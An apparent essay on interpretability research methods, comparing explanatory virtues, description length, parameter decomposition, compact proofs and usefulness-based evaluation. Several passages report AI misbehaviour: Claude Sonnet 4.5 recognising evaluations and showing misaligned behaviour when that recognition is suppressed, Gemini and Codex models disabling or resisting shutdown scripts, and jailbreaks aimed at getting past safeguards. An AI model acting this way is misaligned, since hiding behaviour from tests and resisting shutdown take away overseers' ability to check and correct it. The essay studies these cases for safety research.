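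An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details spoils its predictions. In Deutsch's example, the Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter when her daughter was in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict the same winters. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted can't be altered so freely, and it also correctly implies that Australia has winter when Greece has summer.

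"Evaluating Explanations" rates four methods by how much attention they give to each virtue:

- Clustering, which groups similar inputs and describes a typical member, is simple and falsifiable, but it gives no causes and may fail on unusual inputs.
- SAEs make predictions beyond their training data. They are easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason and some entries hardly affect the output.
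- Circuits are causal and falsifiable, but researchers usually explain one task at a time and have few laws about which circuits to expect.
- Compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy, take account of many of the virtues and come out best.

The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, guided by a rubric. Their claim that the virtues indicate truth relies on philosophers' arguments about science in general. A more direct test would be to build networks with known mechanisms and see whether higher-scoring explanations are more often right.

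### Description length

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary. One can measure simplicity by the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the second of these measures, description length, to SAEs. They imagine using an SAE to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then states, for each set of activations, which entries are active and how strongly. Among SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits.

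Suppose the dictionary has 1,024 entries and 10 are active. Naming one entry takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a list of ten names takes 100 bits. But the order of the names doesn't matter, and the same ten entries can appear in 3,628,800 orders. A code that ignores order needs only

log₂(1,024 choose 10) ≈ 78 bits

If each strength takes 7 bits, the message takes about 148 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper limit, L(B + log₂ D), where L of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits. For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 entries active, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because its reconstruction is not exact.

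Counting bits gives different results from counting active entries. If the ten entries above are either on or off, a researcher could replace the dictionary with one that has an entry for every possible combination of ten. Only one entry would then be active, but identifying it would still take 78 bits, and the new dictionary would have about 3 × 10²³ entries.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split an entry. Suppose two properties are each present in half of all inputs. Using one entry for each property requires 2 bits in total. If the properties are independent, separate entries for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" are each active a quarter of the time and require 2.43 bits in total, so splitting is worse, even though fewer entries are active on average. If the properties usually occur together, so that 45% of inputs have both and 5% have each one alone, the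 three entries require 1.57 bits, so splitting is better.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the description-length criterion on SAEs for images of handwritten digits. The SAEs that gave the shortest descriptions had dictionary entries that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had entries that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had entries that looked like small fragments. "Evaluating Explanations" says that using description length avoids unwanted feature splitting, determines the size of the dictionary and makes explanations unique. These claims go beyond the 2024 experiments, which did not include a language model.

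A short description isn't necessarily a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. "Interpretability as Compression" therefore also requires that people can understand each entry without knowing which others are active.

### Decomposing the weights

Sharkey also helped apply description length to a network's weights. The first version of parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), writes the list of all the weights, θ, as a sum of components of the same length:

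θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on each input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output. The researchers use gradients to estimate which ones matter, run the network with only those, and penalise any difference.
- Simplicity: each component uses little machinery, which they measure by the rank of its weight matrices. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.

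In the bank's loan network, one component could contain the burden neuron's weights and another the margin neuron's. Computing Marta's score requires both components. For an applicant without debts, the burden is zero even if its component is removed, so the margin component is enough. Each component matches one neuron in this example, but the method also allows a component to spread across many neurons and layers.

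Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The method required too much computation for large networks, because every component has as many parameters as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and grouping those that tend to be active together. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers, and judged the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger ones. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results after restricting further training to the one piece whose description mentioned only German, which is slight evidence that the pieces correspond to something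 real.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by what one can prove with it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

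A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. It uses the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways to construct such proofs, four of which appear in the table.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
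| Use the separate paths through the network | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The most accurate proof uses no explanation, so researchers have to weigh accuracy against length. Proofs of a given type also tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed. This suggests that explanations do better by this method when they match the network more closely.

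The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% is only a rough measure of what the explanation misses, because it also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. One trick doubled the guarantee, but it relies on the fact that some parts of the network barely vary, so the effect of the proof writer's skill is hard to separate from the effect of gaps in the explanation.

Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle to larger proofs. A network's small irregularities mostly don't build up when it runs, but without an explanation for this, a proof has to assume that they do. In one case, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, one could understand how a network works and still be unable to prove much about it.

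### Whether simplicity depends on the language

The number of bits in a description depends on the code. In the earlier example, a layer represents pictures with one of two colours and one of two shapes. If we code each dictionary entry separately, entries for the two colours and two shapes need 4 bits per picture, while entries for the four combinations need 3.2, so the combinations seem simpler. A code that uses the fact that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape needs 2 bits with either dictionary.

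The length of an explanation also depends on the words available. The neuron for cats and cars has a shorter description in a language with a word for V shapes. Someone could invent a language in which their favourite explanation is a single word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly account for this by defining description length relative to a background theory.

The usual reply comes from the mathematics of shortest programs. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x in two general-purpose programming languages, then

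|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on x. The reason is that one can always add a translator to the program. An invented word is therefore not free, since the translator has to contain its definition. This is a good answer to contrived languages when there is a lot of data. It doesn't decide close cases, such as the coloured shapes, where the best codes for the two dictionaries are equally short. And because nobody can compute the shortest program in general, researchers still have to choose a code.

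One could also measure simplicity in the language of the people who need the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has. Simplicity measured this way can be a guide to what people will understand, but it is weaker evidence of truth, because training did not depend on the audience's vocabulary. Parameter decomposition partly avoids this problem by measuring the rank of weight matrices instead of the length of sentences. Rank is still a choice, and counting nonzero weights instead might give different components.

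### When several explanations fit

Preferring a simpler explanation does not add evidence for it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask instead what a researcher is entitled to claim from each kind of result.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a property | The activations carry the information | Whether the network uses it |
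| Ablating a part changes the output | The part matters | What the part does |
| Experiments identify what several parts do | The parts have those roles | How the parts depend on one another |
| A pattern recurs across networks or conditions | The pattern is stable | Whether it also holds outside such models |

They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and that choosing neurons, directions or circuits as the unit of explanation is a hypothesis. Much of this agrees with Harding's tests and with the ladder of causal claims that Joshi and colleagues use. Their advice on competing explanations is more useful. They recommend that a researcher state what operation each explanation assigns to a part, then look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

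In an experiment on mice preparing to move, both halves of a brain area were active before the movement. This fitted three explanations: each half worked alone, both stored the same plan, or each depended on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The halves were therefore partly redundant, and each could restore the other's activity. Simplicity would have been a poor guide to choosing between the explanations, because the answer combined elements of them.

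If no experiment distinguishes between the explanations, a researcher can still claim what they have in common. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can have different dictionary entries that occupy much the same subspaces. A researcher could then report the subspace and leave open how to divide it. This is more cautious than choosing the simplest dictionary, but the explanations may sometimes have little of interest in common.

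Researchers took a criterion for SAEs and the conditions for parameter decomposition from the idea of description length, which came more from information theory than from philosophers' accounts of explanation. The four-part definition and the framework of virtues came too late to have produced most of the methods they classify, and the definition does not seem to have led anyone to abandon a method that later worked.

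## Judging interpretability by usefulness instead of explanation

Some researchers think interpretability does not need a definition of explanation or a list of explanatory virtues. They would choose important tasks and count a method as progress if it does one of them better than simpler methods.

### Alice, Bob and the training data

Stephen Casper argues for judging interpretability by its usefulness in *EIS II* (2023), part of a series on interpretability for engineers. He starts from a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. In his parable, a skilled researcher, Alice, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and offers five types of evidence for her account of the mechanism. When a colleague edits the network based on that account, it begins to classify gorillas as humans. Another character,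 Bob, knows nothing about neural networks but notices that the training data include very few black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

Casper drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but then stopped caring about definitions. He argues that engineers should treat interpretability tools as interchangeable with other ways of learning about a model, such as measuring its accuracy or inspecting its training data, and judge them all by the same standard. He quotes Krishnan's 2020 objection that people who make interpretability the goal mistake one possible solution for the problem.

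The parable is a good argument against always preferring explanations like Alice's. But Bob also has an explanation for the mistake, which is that the model saw too few black people in training. In Räz's terms, the dataset is Bob's explanans, and retraining is an intervention that tests it. Google's actual response separates usefulness from explanation more clearly. According to a comment on Casper's post, as of 2018 the company had stopped its software from labelling anything as a gorilla, which removed the offensive label without explaining why the model had produced it.

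### What Google DeepMind gave up

Nanda's team used to aim for near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why they stopped. Progress had disappointed them. SAE reconstructions still contained large errors, and interventions gave unclear results because other parts of a model compensate for a disabled one. Most techniques also struggled with models that reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, these models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

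The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the team that it was closer to the goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new methods only when those fail.

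Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

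In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team could investigate this without looking inside the model. They read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim, though they think some people should continue with it. They also made SAE research a lower priority and stopped treating reconstruction error as a good measure of progress. They still define mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour, but they now also accept projects that use the internals only to control a model, or that explain its behaviour without looking inside. They concede that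 such projects are no longer mechanistic interpretability, but say that the terminology is unimportant.

### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment comparing probes that contributed to the change. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those that came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE entries to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because it would pick up fewer accidental patterns.

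They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts used new jailbreaks and new ways of making a harmful text harmless, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. The linear probe had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 on these prompts. Most probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 entries were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

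A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also lost accuracy. Its score fell by 0.048 on the new prompts but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the datasets. An entry for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones suspiciously well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

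Smith and colleagues' prediction was wrong, but they couldn't tell why from the scores. Harmful intent may not consist of a few simple concepts, or it may consist of concepts that these SAEs failed to learn. The first possibility would be a reason to abandon SAEs for this task, and the second would be a reason to improve them. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

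### Detecting concepts and steering towards them

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a wider range of methods on 500 concepts, taken from existing labels for SAE entries in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote most of the 144 training examples. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts that contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean:

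score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
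| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the model, and SAEs did worse than simple alternatives at both detecting concepts and steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAEs, which is another case where a direction in the activations carries information but has little effect on the output. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods without using the model's activations. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model.

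Wu and colleagues warned that the SAEs' poor results were partly due to their labels, which came from an automatic process that tended to miss abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling entries with the tags that people put on posts in online forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check for effects on the output. With these, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better. In the original study, LoRA had scored roughly 0.6 on that model and SAEs less than 0.2.

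This partly reverses the earlier result. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the entries that matched best, so it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good entry for whichever concept someone needs. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler. But on the rating for the concept alone, the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting, so simpler labels can't account for the whole improvement.

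### The argument from usefulness

The case for replacing the analysis of explanation with useful tasks goes roughly like this:

1. Judging methods by their usefulness excludes none of them in advance.
2. Comparing them with simpler methods exposes explanations that only feel right.
3. Analysing explanation beforehand can exclude good methods and does not expose bad explanations any better.
4. So researchers should choose useful tasks instead.

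There is good evidence that judging interpretability by usefulness can expose bad explanations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising for detecting poor data and spurious correlations, until simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had repeatedly tricked them. A readable list of SAE entries would not have shown them that simpler methods worked about as well.

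Judging interpretability by usefulness excludes no methods, but it does exclude some aims. AxBench starts with a list of concepts, whereas much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that they might find something nobody has thought to list. Nanda's team accepts this and still recommends SAEs for discovery. A researcher who judged SAEs by AxBench alone would have no reason to keep using them for discovery.

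### What a task takes for granted

Choosing a task involves assumptions about what matters and how to measure it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. One test trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, then removes the SAE entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At one setting, the score on this seemingly useful task fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better. A second test, which checks whether removing entries damages one classifier without damaging others, had the same fault.

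Chanin also trained slightly different versions of one kind of SAE. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Nanda's team had stopped relying on. An SAE can also reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the underlying features. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

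Google DeepMind's team anticipates part of this objection. They warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they are going to lie, and they advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could mislead them. This is a good reply, but it requires the conceptual analysis that the argument was supposed to replace. Chanin applied such analysis to "quality of an SAE" instead of "explanation" when, before running his tests, he listed five conditions that a good measure should meet, such as rising during training and giving the same result when repeated.

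The Claude example needs similar care. Subtracting the direction made the model misbehave more often, but the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as the recognition of tests. In that case, the 8% would be a side effect of the intervention, not behaviour the model had been hiding. Nanda's team doubts this but calls it an important confounder to check for. The usefulness of the result therefore depends on what the direction represents.

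### When conditions change

A method that succeeds at a task can fail when the inputs change. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that combine familiar concepts in new ways. Suppose a layer with two neurons adds up a direction for each concept in a prompt: (1, 0) for harm, (0, 1) for computer code and (−2, 1) for French. Someone trains a probe on harmful prompts with code and harmless French prompts with code.

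| Prompt | Activations | Harmful? | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and code (training) | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| French and code (training) | (−2, 2) | no | no |
| Harm and French (new) | (−1, 1) | yes | no |

The probe outputs yes when the first number is above −0.5. It classifies all its training data correctly but misclassifies harmful prompts in French. No linear probe could classify every combination correctly, because a harmless prompt that contains only code, at (0, 1), lies exactly halfway between the two harmful ones. Someone who knew the three directions could still identify the combination at (−1, 1), because no other combination gives that result.

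Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them present at a time, a suitable non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. SAEs are non-linear, but they also failed on new combinations of concepts, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. When the researchers supplied the correct directions and solved for each input separately, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

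Defenders of proxy tasks can reply that a harder task would solve the problem. Smith and colleagues did test their probes on new jailbreaks, and the linear probe passed. But researchers can't test every possible change, so they need some idea of which ones are likely to cause problems. In this case, the idea came from the superposition hypothesis, which is itself an attempt at explanation.

### Work that has no use yet

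A commenter on Casper's post compares new methods to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise. People might have given up on electric cars if they had judged them only by that comparison. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay similarly imagines Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would be useful within ten years.

Nanda's team agrees that the most important discoveries may come from undirected curiosity and that some researchers should work that way, but they think too many already do. They suggest that researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that could confirm what they found. Anyone who finds no such task may extend the period once. This is a reasonable way to keep people from spending years on fruitless work. Examples of undirected success, such as Newton, leave out the undirected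 projects that came to nothing.

Still, the rule would have put some of the successes the essay reports at risk. Lindsey's work on Claude's recognition of tests began when he wondered what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they produced anything measurable. The essay admits that the project might have made no progress if they had looked for tasks from the start. It allows Lindsey's team more freedom because they have good judgement and early access to new models. This may be fair, but it makes the rule depend on knowing beforehand whose curiosity will lead to useful results.

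### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao replied to Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still wants to understand fully how neural networks work, partly for the practical reason that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on when something puzzling happens. He argues that claims of this programme's failure are exaggerated, because researchers keep finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful.

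A commenter objected that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. It would avoid this problem to aim only for someone to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. This weaker aim is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism, and about as hard to test.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability against methods that don't try to explain anything favors work that beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. In AxBench, for example, prompting is best at steering models but doesn't explain how they follow the prompt. Google DeepMind's team answers that understanding can itself be the task. They cite a study in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. The team also accepts predictions as tasks, such as predicting that a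 certain change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

This answers much of the objection, but it also reintroduces an account of explanation. Predicting what a model would do under a different prompt, or with a direction removed, means answering Woodward's what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Nanda's team has adopted a working standard close to Woodward's without arguing for it. Gao's programme could meet the same standard, and Nanda's team says it would welcome a complicated reverse-engineering method that worked. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to wait for such a method. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) holds that each side is right about something important and has missed something.

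### Van Fraassen's pragmatism

Van Fraassen also thinks a good explanation depends on what someone wants to know. But he judges it as an answer to a why-question with a contrast class and a relevance relation, not by its success at a task. Blocking the label "gorilla" succeeded at a task but did not answer why the model had applied it to people. An answer can also be correct but have no practical use, for example if it identifies a cause nobody can change.

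The shutdown case shows why the contrast matters. Conflicting instructions are a good explanation of why Gemini disabled the script instead of letting it run, since Gemini did not resist when given the clearer prompt. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that prompt. Conflicting instructions can't fully explain why those models resisted when Gemini did not. The clearer prompt is enough for someone who only wants to fix Gemini, but anyone who wants to know about future models also needs to ask why the Codex models behaved differently.

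Kitcher and Salmon object that van Fraassen allows any relevance relation in an explanation, even astral influence. Judging interpretability by usefulness partly answers this objection. If a task requires new predictions, researchers can reject astral influence because the positions of the planets won't help them make any. But this requirement doesn't determine which predictions are worth making.

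None of the linear probe, the direction subtracted from Claude or the clearer prompt for Gemini came from a philosophical account of explanation, so analysing explanation beforehand made no difference on these tasks. Analysing what a task measures did help, because it supplied controls that Chanin used to expose errors in tests researchers were relying on. Judging methods by usefulness can also rule them out too early. Smith and colleagues cited the poor steering results of SAEs on AxBench as one reason for moving away from SAEs, but a year later Jørgensen and Hansen showed that much of that failure came from the labels.
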